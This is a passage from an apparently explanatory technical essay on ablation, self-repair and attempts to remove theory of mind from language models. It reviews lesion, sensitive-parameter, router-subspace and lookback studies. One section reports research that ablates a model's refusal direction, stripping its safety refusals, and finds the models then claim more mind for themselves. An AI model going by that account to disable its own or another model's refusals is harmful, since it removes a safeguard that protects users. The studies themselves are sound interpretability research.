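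A model can partly compensate for an ablated part without having a backup that switches on when something breaks. Suppose one part of a model adds 4 to the score of the right answer, a later part always subtracts half of whatever the first part adds, and everything else contributes 6. The score is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. Without the first part, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the score is 6. The score falls by only 2, though the first part was contributing 4 directly, because the later part's contribution rises from −2 to 0 under the same rule. Holding the later part at −2 during the ablation gives a score of 4, and the drop then matches the first part's direct contribution.

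Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this, and they call the later part a counterweight. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference in score between the right and the wrong verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the verdict. A backup that switches on would show no response until the signal became weak enough, whereas a counterweight would respond in proportion:

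contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the neurons, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation.

This is good evidence for one task, in which the model gives its verdict in a single token, but it does not establish that all self-repair has this form. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded from a broader study that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

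Other recent work supports the idea that parts of a model normally oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo some of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. A layer also corrected more when the previous layer had written more. If an ablation shrinks one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction should shrink too, so the net loss should be smaller than the amount removed.

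*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied a small model, Pythia-410M, by removing, one at a time, ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text. Heads that normally oppose them by suppressing copied text gradually stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this increase, so the backup must depend on less direct routes through the model.

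The model's compensation seems to depend on what the ablation removes as well as how much. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in an image model, disturbances of the same size but unrelated content did not set off the same compensation. Ablating a random direction as a control may therefore trigger less compensation than ablating the fitted direction, in which case the estimate of the specific effect will be too small.

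Even after a direction is ablated at every layer, later layers can write the same information along another direction or reduce their suppression of other components that support the behaviour. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one at a time will have no effect, and a developer might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

If ablation has only a weak effect, the developer can estimate a new direction at the later layers of the ablated model, where a backup would show up, and ablate the old and new directions together. It also helps to remove half of the component along the direction, then all of it, then reverse its sign. A behaviour that changes steadily across these steps depends on the direction, even if full ablation leaves much of the behaviour in place.

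## What happened when researchers tried to remove theory of mind

Researchers who have tried to remove theory of mind from language models have mostly used unit lesions, which set chosen activation values to zero, instead of ablating a direction. They chose the units with a localizer, a method from brain research. People in a scanner read some stories that require an ability and some similar stories that don't, and researchers look for brain regions that respond more to the first kind. In a language model, researchers can look for units that respond more to the first kind, set their activations to zero, and see which tests the model then fails.

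### Ten stories about beliefs, ten about photographs

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, first tried this on language. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 equally long strings of made-up words, and recorded the activation of every unit. A unit is one entry of the residual stream at the output of one layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units. For each unit, they computed a t-statistic by subtracting its average activation on the made-up words from its average on the sentences, then dividing by the standard error of that difference. They selected the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics.

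Zeroing these units badly damaged all ten models tested. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. Zeroing even 0.125% of the units considerably lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while zeroing as many random units hardly changed them.

The results for theory of mind were much weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a standard localizer that contrasts ten stories about false beliefs with ten about "false photographs", which are pictures, maps or signs that show something outdated or misleading. The contrast follows the same reasoning as Zaitchik's photograph story. They then tested ten models with at most 13 billion parameters on ToMi, a benchmark of short, computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object. In some stories another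 character misses the move and so has a false belief, and in others that character watches it. A model that had lost theory of mind and just named the object's real location would fail the false-belief questions but pass the true-belief ones.

In four of the ten models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, lesioning the selected units did more harm than lesioning random ones. The other six, including Phi-3.5-Mini, showed no significant difference. The paper gives a very small p-value for the four models combined, but that figure is hard to interpret because those models are grouped for having shown the effect.

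Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They used the same twenty stories, tested 11 language models of up to 72 billion parameters, and added two benchmarks. OpenToM has more complex stories than ToMi, and FanToM uses conversations among several people. They zeroed the 1% of units most active for the false-belief stories and compared the damage with that from zeroing two control sets of the same size. One set contained random units, drawn 15 times for each model, and the other contained the units least active for the task.

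Lesioning the units chosen with belief stories did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than the control lesions did. Jamaa and colleagues also chose units with a different localizer, which contrasts hard sums with easy ones. Brain researchers use it to find regions that respond to many kinds of mental effort. Zeroing these arithmetic units lowered theory-of-mind scores more than zeroing the belief-story units did on all three benchmarks.

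One possible explanation is that the units that respond to hard sums support something all of these tests require, such as keeping several pieces of information apart. Theory of mind would then be shared, meaning that other abilities use the same parts of the model and removing those parts harms them all. This is a different obstacle from a distributed ability, which many parts contribute to and no single part is sufficient for.

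The other explanation is that the localizer doesn't work well on these models. On a maths benchmark, zeroing the units least active for arithmetic harmed performance significantly more than zeroing either the most active units or random ones. If the method can't find the units a model needs for maths, its failure to find units for theory of mind is poor evidence that there are none.

One reason the ablation might fail is that a localizer measures how differently a unit responds to two kinds of text, not how much the model relies on that unit. A unit with a value of 50 on every text has zero contrast, but setting it to zero is a huge change and may do a lot of damage. If another unit reliably goes from 0.1 on photograph stories to 0.3 on belief stories, it will have a high t-statistic, even though zeroing it changes the activation very little.

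### A localizer with 1,400 stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, built a much larger localizer. They took stories from four brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones, 100 for each of 14 conditions. One set contrasts false beliefs and desires with outdated photographs, plain descriptions and mechanical causes. Another contrasts lies and irony with literal and meaningless remarks. The third is about economic games, and the fourth is about knowingly harming someone.

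The game stories are the most closely matched. In one, Nora has 20 euros to share with Ben, and if he rejects her offer, neither gets anything. She means to offer him half, but a glitch turns her offer into one euro, and Ben rejects it. The question that requires theory of mind is what Ben believes about Nora's offer, and the control question is how much money he now has. Both questions are about the same story, so a difference in activations can't come from differences in the number of people or the amount of emotion in the story.

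The researchers built eight localizers from these sets. Some pool the stories in a set, while stricter ones score each unit by its lowest t-statistic across all pairs of conditions. A unit that responds much more to beliefs than to descriptions of objects, but no more to beliefs than to photographs, gets a low score from the stricter localizers.

The researchers tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They zeroed at most 1% of the units in each model. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with contrasts close to zero. They then tested theory of mind and pragmatics on 19 to 24 datasets per model. They measured general language ability with a grammar benchmark and a benchmark on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

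The lesions lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35), and this exceeded the loss from control lesions by 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11). These numbers are regression coefficients. They don't mean that accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, or by a quarter of a point. Tsvilodub and colleagues used beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, which normally works with the log-odds of a correct answer:

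log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that gets 70% of the questions right has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The lesion aimed at theory of mind subtracts 0.25, leaving 0.60, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64.5%. A control lesion, which targets nothing in particular, subtracts 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 and lowers accuracy to 65.9%. The theory-of-mind lesion therefore lowers accuracy by about 5.5 points, compared with about 4 for the control. The specific effect, in the sense used earlier, is the difference of about 1.4 points.

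Averaging over all eight localizers hides large differences between them.

| Localizer | Loss in theory of mind | Excess over control lesion | Loss in general language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs and desires, strict | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All four sets pooled | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Knowing harm | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
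| Lies and irony | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Beliefs, desires, lies and irony, strict | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lies and irony, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

With five of the eight localizers, the control lesion harmed theory of mind slightly more than the targeted one did, though none of these five differences is reliably different from zero. The overall effect comes from the other three localizers. For the model that starts at 70%, lesioning the units chosen with economic games lowers the score by about 14 points, compared with 2 for the control. Lesioning the units chosen with the pooled beliefs-and-desires set lowers it by about 8 points, compared with 1.5.

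These are substantial effects, but the lesions also damaged other abilities. Pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than with control lesions. The researchers had predicted this because they suspected that models use the same mechanism to reason about minds and to work out what speakers mean. The result suggests that it may be hard to remove theory of mind from a model without also harming its ability to hold a conversation.

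Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking on 13 of the models. In this test, a model reads what several boxes contain and has to say what is in one of them, so no one's beliefs are involved. For most localizers, including the three that worked, lesions harmed entity tracking more than they harmed theory of mind or pragmatics. They harmed analogies less consistently. False-belief stories also require a model to keep track of what is where, so part of the loss in theory of mind may be a failure to follow the story. The control questions and the photograph version of the Sally story are meant to detect this failure.

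One of the researchers' main predictions was that the lesions would harm pragmatics more than general language, and it failed. The estimated difference was 0.17, but its interval ran from −0.07 to 0.41, which includes zero. Their prediction that general language would not suffer counts as confirmed, because the estimated loss of 0.13 had an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes zero. But that interval also includes 0.25, the amount theory of mind fell, so general language may have fallen as much.

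Predictions also failed for single localizers. The economic-games lesion had the largest effect on theory of mind and was the only one that reliably harmed general language (0.36, interval 0.06 to 0.64). The strict lies-and-irony lesion didn't reliably lower theory-of-mind scores, and it harmed pragmatics less than its control did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling because recognising lies and irony is the part of theory of mind closest to pragmatics.

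The control lesions may also do too little damage for a fair comparison. They zero units that barely respond to the differences between the stories, whereas the selected units vary a lot from text to text. If units that vary a lot also matter for many tasks, zeroing them will impair the model more in general, and some of the extra damage will be unrelated to theory of mind. A better control would zero random units that vary as much as the selected ones.

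### Whether poor localizers explain the weak effects

An obvious objection to the 2025 results is that twenty stories are too few to find the right units. Both papers acknowledge that their localizers were limited, and simple arithmetic supports this.

Selecting the top 1% of units always yields a set, even if no unit in the model responds differently to beliefs and photographs. In that case, with ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would still have a t-statistic above 2.55 by chance. In the Llama model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,300 units, as many as the researchers zeroed.

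Now suppose some unit really does respond more to beliefs, by half a standard deviation. With n stories of each kind, its expected t-statistic is

0.5 × √(n/2)

For ten stories this is 1.1, below the threshold of 2.55, so the unit would pass only about one time in ten. It rises to 3.5 for 100 stories, and the unit would then pass the corresponding threshold almost nine times in ten. A localizer with ten stories therefore selects units mostly by chance unless the true differences are very large. The comparison with language was also uneven, because the language localizer had 240 examples of each kind.

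The larger localizer partly supports this reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues also contrasted false beliefs with photographs, among other things, and found a clear excess over the control with 100 stories per condition. But they also used many more test sets and recorded activations at the last token before the answer, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over the whole text. Repeating the newer experiment with ten random stories per condition, and everything else the same, would show how much the number of stories matters.

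Lesioning the units chosen by a large, reliable localizer can still have no specific effect on theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested reliability by choosing units with 90% of the stories and checking whether they also responded differently on the remaining 10%. The localizer that pooled all four sets and the one about knowing harm each passed in at least nine of ten splits, but lesioning the units they chose harmed theory of mind no more than the controls did. The strict localizers passed in only five to seven splits, yet the strict version for beliefs and desires had a small specific effect. So the weak results can't all be due to small or noisy localizers. A unit may respond reliably to stories about harm even if the model doesn't use it to infer what anyone thinks.

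The size of the lesion may also matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model may use more or fewer than 1% of its units for theory of mind. Larger lesions would presumably lower the scores further, but they would also disable more of the units that other abilities need. Self-repair may also hide part of a lesion's effect.

The reply explains much of the failure in 2025. It doesn't support the idea that theory of mind has its own separate set of units, because the lesions that worked best also harmed the tracking of objects in boxes. The best localizers seem to have found units that the model needs to follow a situation, including what people believe about it.

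### Removing refusal without losing theory of mind

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested whether safety training that discourages a model from claiming to be conscious also weakens its theory of mind. This was a reasonable worry because, in people, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself. To imitate models without that training, they ablated the refusal direction, not a theory-of-mind direction, in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the results with the original models.

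After refusal was ablated, the models gave themselves much higher ratings for having a mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, these ratings rose by 2.87 for being an agent, 2.37 for having a soul, 2.10 for being conscious, 1.82 for being sentient and 1.16 for being a person. The models' ratings of mind also rose by 2.28 for chatbots in general, 2.13 for technology such as robots and 1.62 for animals. Hardly any of the requests used to find the refusal direction treated the model as having a mind, so these changes are a side effect of removing refusal.

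Theory of mind changed little on the three tests Kim and colleagues used. MoToMQA has true-or-false questions about what characters think and want, and factual questions about the same stories. HI-ToM has stories in which several people move objects and tell each other, sometimes in private, where the objects are. SimpleToM includes questions such as what a shopper will do after she picks up a can of soup without knowing it contains broken glass. The researchers scored each answer as 0 or 100, so the coefficients here are percentage points.

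| Test | Change with written reasoning | p-value | Change without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | +2.4 | .485 | −3.3 |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 | .063 | +2.0 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | .752 | +0.3 |
| MoToMQA, facts | +3.8 | .314 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +2.1 | .162 | +1.6 |

The 4.17-point fall on HI-ToM is close to the usual threshold for significance (p = .063). Running many tests produces some low p-values by chance, and correcting for this raises the p-value to .567. Even without the correction, the paper's standard error of 2.5 points implies a p-value nearer to .10. The HI-ToM score rose when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The fall is therefore probably noise, although the standard error allows for a true loss of up to about 9 points.

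The MoToMQA result is even less certain, because the test has only 70 questions about mental states. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the result is compatible with a change between a loss of 5 points and a gain of nearly 10. SimpleToM has 400 questions and gives a narrower range, from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4. The two results rule out a collapse of theory of mind in these models, but not a modest loss.

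Kim and colleagues also compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They computed a safety direction from refusing and compliant answers, a mind-attribution direction from answers that affirm or deny that things such as robots have minds, and a theory-of-mind direction from right and wrong answers about characters' mental states. At the last layer, training increased the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions from 97° to 122° and reduced the angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions from 85° to 77°.

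As before, the squared cosine of each angle gives the share that ablation would remove. The cosine of 122° is −0.53, so ablating the safety direction in the trained model would remove 28% of a component along the mind-attribution direction. The cosine of 77° is 0.22, so it would remove about 5% of a component along the theory-of-mind direction. This matches what happened to the answers, though only loosely, because the researchers ablated a direction from a different contrast than the one they used for the angles.

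The pattern also holds across layers. On average, training lowered the cosine between safety and mind attribution by 0.167 and barely changed the cosine between safety and theory of mind (+0.001). Questions about the physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, showed no significant shift, so the change relates to attributing minds and not to robots as a topic.

The experiment is good evidence that ablating a direction can change a model's tendency to claim it has a mind while leaving mostly intact its capability to work out what a shopper knows about her soup. It has no bearing on whether theory of mind is distributed, because the researchers removed a direction that hardly overlaps with their theory-of-mind direction. They would have seen much the same result if the capability lay entirely along that theory-of-mind direction.

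The researchers computed a theory-of-mind direction but never ablated it. It is also unclear what ablating it would have shown, because the direction is the difference between right and wrong answers about a story, and this may represent whether an answer is correct rather than anything about minds.

### Removing a model's way of reporting beliefs

The experiment in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) comes closer to removing theory of mind with directions. Models read short texts of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". To complete both correctly, a model must keep Anna's belief separate from the truth.

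The researchers looked for small subspaces that control the answer. They copied an activation's component in a subspace from one prompt into another, and trained the subspace until the copying changed the answer as intended. Suppose the component comes from a prompt where Anna believes the cup is red and is copied into one where she believes it is blue. If the model now answers "red", the subspace carries the colour.

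The search found two kinds of subspace. One holds the colour, whether it is what Anna believes or what is true. A subspace trained to change the model's answers about beliefs changed its answers about reality almost as well (89% to 95% as strongly in the main tests). The other kind acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. Steele and colleagues call this kind a router, and found separate routers for belief and reality, nearly at right angles to each other.

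They then ablated the routers while the models ran normally, using the same kind of projection as directional ablation but for several directions at once. Removing the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero in OLMo-2-7B and from 60% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B. The answers moved towards the true colour, the mistake three-year-olds make in the Sally story. Removing the reality router had the opposite effect, and removing a random eight-dimensional subspace made little difference.

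This is by far the most complete loss in any of these experiments, and it came from removing a small subspace. So at least one thing a model needs for false-belief questions, selecting a character's view over the facts, can lie along a few directions. A lesion study could miss this because those directions may be spread across thousands of units.

But this is far from removing theory of mind. The text states what Anna believes, so the model only has to report the belief, not infer it. In other tests, Steele and colleagues used beliefs that a model must infer from what a character saw. Changing which event the character had witnessed changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases, so the model can make the inference. But they tested the ablation only on stated beliefs. A model without its belief router might still work out what Sally thinks but be unable to say so when asked directly.

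The tests were also narrow. The prompts came from a few templates, every answer was a single colour, and the paper reports no tests of conversation, pragmatics or general knowledge after the ablation. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly even before the ablation. In a related Qwen model, the router also worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced", so it does more than recognise one verb. It is unknown whether the router helps a model predict what people will do or notice that a user is mistaken.

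The subspace that holds the colour is the simplest example of the sharing problem. Copying a component into it changed answers about both beliefs and facts, so ablating it would probably leave a model unable to report either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup is. The routers are more promising targets because there are separate ones for belief and reality.

### What unit lesions can't show about directions

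None of these studies ablated a single direction for theory of mind and measured what the model lost. The claim that theory of mind is too distributed for directional ablation rests mainly on experiments that lesioned units instead. Lesioning units can fail to remove an ability even when one direction carries all of it.

Suppose theory of mind lay along one direction r in a model with 4,096 entries per layer, and every entry of r had the same size, 1/64. An activation with a component of a along r would have a/64 in every entry from that component. Zeroing 41 entries, or 1%, would remove 41/4,096 of the component and leave 99%. Even if the lesion hit different entries at each of 32 layers and nothing restored the loss, about 72% of the component (0.99³²) would remain at the end, whereas directional ablation would remove all of it.

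Real directions have larger entries in some units than in others, and a localizer tends to select the units with larger entries, so a real lesion would remove more than this. Zeroing very few units can have a drastic effect, as the language lesions show. But a lesion can leave a behaviour intact even when a single direction controls it, as happened when Liu and colleagues zeroed language neurons. The failed lesions of 2025 are therefore weak evidence against the existence of a theory-of-mind direction.

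The evidence that theory of mind shares components with other abilities is somewhat better, because it comes from lesions that had an effect. Units chosen for arithmetic or for beliefs mattered for several abilities. This doesn't establish that those abilities share a direction. Each unit contributes to many directions, so a lesion may damage two abilities whose directions are at right angles, while directional ablation could remove one and spare the other. Disturbing a sparse set of weights also lowered theory-of-mind scores, which is another reason not to assume that theory of mind is distributed.

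To settle this, a researcher could start from pairs like the one about Nora and Ben, where the same story comes with a question about a belief and a question about a fact, and estimate directions from half of the stories. They could then ablate one, two, three, five and eight of these directions at every layer and, as a control, random subspaces that remove as much of the activation. The tests on the remaining stories should cover false beliefs, true beliefs, outdated photographs and objects in boxes, and some should require the model to act on a belief instead of naming it.

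If the model failed the false-belief questions but still did well on the other tests, theory of mind would be removable after all, at least in that model. If it also failed the photograph stories, the directions would represent something more general, such as keeping two versions of a situation apart. If its scores dropped only once it stopped writing coherent text, there would be direct evidence, which is now lacking, that theory of mind is too distributed or too widely shared to remove.

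## Whether a few critical parts make theory of mind removable

One result seems to contradict the failed lesions of 2025. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, report that changing about 0.001% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, greatly lowers its theory-of-mind scores. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, wrote that the ability originates from this small subset. If that were right, a developer could remove theory of mind just by finding and removing those parameters.

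### Finding the sensitive parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for parameters that strongly affect a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. They measured the loss on the last token of short stories about beliefs. In a trained model, the loss is usually near a minimum, so a small change δ to one parameter raises it by approximately

increase in loss ≈ ½hδ²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameter changes. They estimated h by taking the slope of the loss on each story, squaring it, and averaging the squares. If a parameter has a slope of +3 on one story and −3 on another, the average slope is zero, but the average square is 9, so the parameter counts as sensitive.

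The researchers selected a tiny proportion of parameters with the highest values in each weight matrix. Changing all of these lowered theory-of-mind scores but made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. So they ranked the parameters again by their effect on web text, and dropped from the selection those near the top of both rankings. They replaced each remaining selected parameter with the average of the unselected parameters in the same matrix.

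This procedure protects only the parameters that matter most for language. In Llama-3-8B, the proportion was 0.003%, or about 500 of the 16.8 million entries in one attention query matrix. The list for web text was equally short, so a parameter that ranked 600th for web text would not be on it, even though it matters more for language than nearly all the others.

The belief stories also differ from web text in ways that have nothing to do with beliefs. To finish a sentence about where James will look for his keys, a model has to retrieve the word "drawer" from several sentences back. Most words in web text are easier to predict from the words just before them. Parameters that matter for the stories but not for web text may therefore retrieve earlier words. Ranking parameters on photograph stories too, and dropping those that scored highly on both kinds of story, would have been a better way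 to isolate belief reasoning.

### Lower scores on true beliefs too

Wu and colleagues tested the models on Kosinski's two kinds of story. In unexpected-contents stories, a container has a misleading label, like the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In unexpected-transfer stories, someone moves an object, as in Sally's story. Each story has a false-belief version and three in which the character's belief is true, for example because she looked inside the bag or saw the move. The average score covers all eight versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

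| Model | Average score | False belief, contents | False belief, transfer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | 55.0 → 25.0 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.81 → 51.69 | 87.5 → 96.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 → 38.13 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
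| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 → 63.44 | 74.0 → 73.0 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of their false-belief scores, a much larger loss than most unit lesions caused. Their perplexity also rose by about a fifth. A developer would probably not accept a model this much worse at predicting text, although Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal.

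The two Instruct models, which were further trained as assistants, behaved differently. Both got better at false beliefs about contents, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly tripled its score. The average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell because it did worse on true beliefs. Its score dropped from 89.5 to 66.5 when someone had told the character what was really in the container, and from 41 to 17 when the character had looked inside. The model may have started naming what the label says whether or not the character knows the real contents, which would raise false-belief scores without improving its reasoning about beliefs.

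As on the ToMi benchmark, a model that had lost only theory of mind should fail the false-belief versions and pass all the true-belief ones. Instead, across the 14 models other than Jamba, false-belief scores fell by an average of 8.7 points and true-belief scores by 12.7, each about a fifth of the original score. On average, then, the change made the models worse at answering questions about these stories in general, with no particular effect on false-belief questions.

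The averages also overstate the effect. For each model, Wu and colleagues tried 25 proportions, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported the one with the largest loss in theory of mind. If scores varied by chance between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of 25 would typically be about 4 points below their average. Chance variation of that size can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 23 points, but it could explain much of a smaller loss, such as the 6 points that a Llama model from DeepSeek lost. Choosing the proportion on half of the stories and reporting the result on the other half would avoid the problem.

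As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen parameters, which had almost no effect at any proportion. The sensitive parameters are therefore special in some way, but this control can't show that they are special to theory of mind, because most parameters in a large model hardly matter individually.

### Why copying suffered too

The changed parameters affect how the models track word order. In attention, each token has a query vector and each earlier token has a key vector. If their dot product is high, the later token takes in information from the earlier one. All the models except Jamba use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position.

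Suppose one pair rotates by 30° per position. A query at position 5 turns by 150° and a key at position 3 by 90°, so their rotations differ by 60°. The difference is also 60° for a query at position 12 and a key at position 10. The dot product therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their positions in the text. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, and activations tend to be largest in pairs that rotate slowly. The parameters Wu and colleagues identified cluster around the pairs with the largest activations.

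Changing these parameters also weakened the attention sink. Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, which serves as a default when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Wu and colleagues report average vector lengths and angles for places where the sink shifted in Llama-3-8B. Calculated from these averages, the first token's dot product with the query fell from about 22 to 18, while that of a typical other token rose from about −35 to −26. The first token's was still higher, but by less, so other tokens received more attention. In one head, attention moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

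This kind of damage should affect any task that depends on finding the right earlier word, including copying a passage, which requires no understanding of anyone's beliefs. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word, most of the changed models did significantly worse than before, especially on long passages. Scores on MMLU also fell for most models. The largest losses were on subjects such as business ethics, while scores on global facts and high-school mathematics fell little or even improved. Wu and colleagues see a connection between theory of mind and the subjects that suffered most, but that would not explain why copying got worse.

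Jamba is a useful comparison because it mostly uses a different kind of layer, called Mamba, and does not use RoPE. It initially did about as well on the stories as Llama-3-8B, but none of the proportions lowered its average score. Wu and colleagues conclude that Jamba handles theory of mind differently, which may be true. The result also suggests that the method finds a weak point in models with RoPE rather than the place where they store theory of mind, but one model is too few to settle this.

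### Critical parts and separable parts

A part of a model is critical to an ability if damaging it makes the ability fail. It is separable if a developer can remove it without harming other abilities. A developer can't tell whether critical parameters are separable by counting them. For example, an ignition key is a tiny part of a car that the car needs to start, but removing it also disables the radio and the heating.

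Suppose answering the Sally question takes three steps: finding the relevant sentence, working out what Sally saw, and retrieving the word "basket". Copying a sentence takes only the first and third. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the model gets 86% of belief questions and 90% of copying tasks right. The table shows what happens if damage to one step lowers its success rate to 50%.

| Damaged step | Belief questions | Copying |
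|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| Retrieving the word | 45% | 48% |
| Working out what Sally saw | 45% | 90% |

The belief questions alone can't distinguish the two kinds of damage. Wu and colleagues' results look more like damage to retrieval, so the parameters they identified seem critical for theory of mind but shared with other abilities.

Changing these entries also didn't remove a single direction. The weight edit described earlier subtracts r(rᵀW) from a matrix. All the columns of r(rᵀW) are multiples of r, so its rank, the number of independent columns, is one. In Llama-3-8B, the pattern of changed entries had an average rank of 21.7 in the query matrices and 10.5 in the key matrices. These ranks are low for such large matrices, but a few hundred entries concentrated in a few rows or columns can't have a high rank. Query and key matrices also read from the residual stream instead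 of writing to it, so changing them affects which tokens the model attends to and leaves the information in the stream.

### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a model answers questions about beliefs. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

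As the model processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the first character, and Carla, the second, would get the same IDs under any other names. In layers 20 to 34, the IDs for characters and containers are present at their own tokens. By layers 33 to 38, copies are also present at the drink's token. The token "beer" then encodes that beer is the first drink and belongs to the first character and the first container.

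To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model copies the markers for Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt. Attention compares them with the markers at each drink, finds a match at "beer", and retrieves the marker "first drink" but not the word itself. The last token holds this marker in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second comparison finds the drink with the matching marker and retrieves the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these comparisons a lookback.

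Their best evidence is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that a simpler explanation would not predict. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another story, the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the first. If the activation already contained the answer, the model should say "tea", and it did when they copied from a layer after 56. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model said "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

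The model uses a third lookback when the story says that one character can see what the other does. If Bob can observe Carla, he also knows what is in her cup. The model creates a marker for the sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla, and uses it between layers 24 and 31 to retrieve information about her. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's ordering ID, but they aren't certain.

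### Whether the lookup belongs to theory of mind

A model could also use the ordering IDs to answer questions that aren't about beliefs, such as "What did Bob pour into the bottle?" or "What is in the bottle?" Prakash and colleagues draw on earlier studies that found similar IDs when models match objects with their properties, and they describe lookbacks as a basic mechanism for reasoning about a text. If belief questions and these other questions use the same IDs, removing the IDs would leave a model unable to say who did what.

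They tested only questions about beliefs, however, so we don't know whether a plain question about the bottle uses the same subspaces. Two other findings make that plausible. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that lesions aimed at theory of mind also harmed the tracking of objects in boxes, and in Steele and colleagues' experiment, the subspace that holds the cup's colour was used for both beliefs and facts.

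The lookbacks may also explain why Wu and colleagues' change made models worse at both answering belief questions and copying. A lookback works by matching a query with a key, and their change disturbed the queries and keys. No one has tested this connection, and the two studies used models of very different sizes.

Testing whether the markers are shared would not be difficult. To replace the part of an activation in a subspace, Prakash and colleagues computed

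h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o

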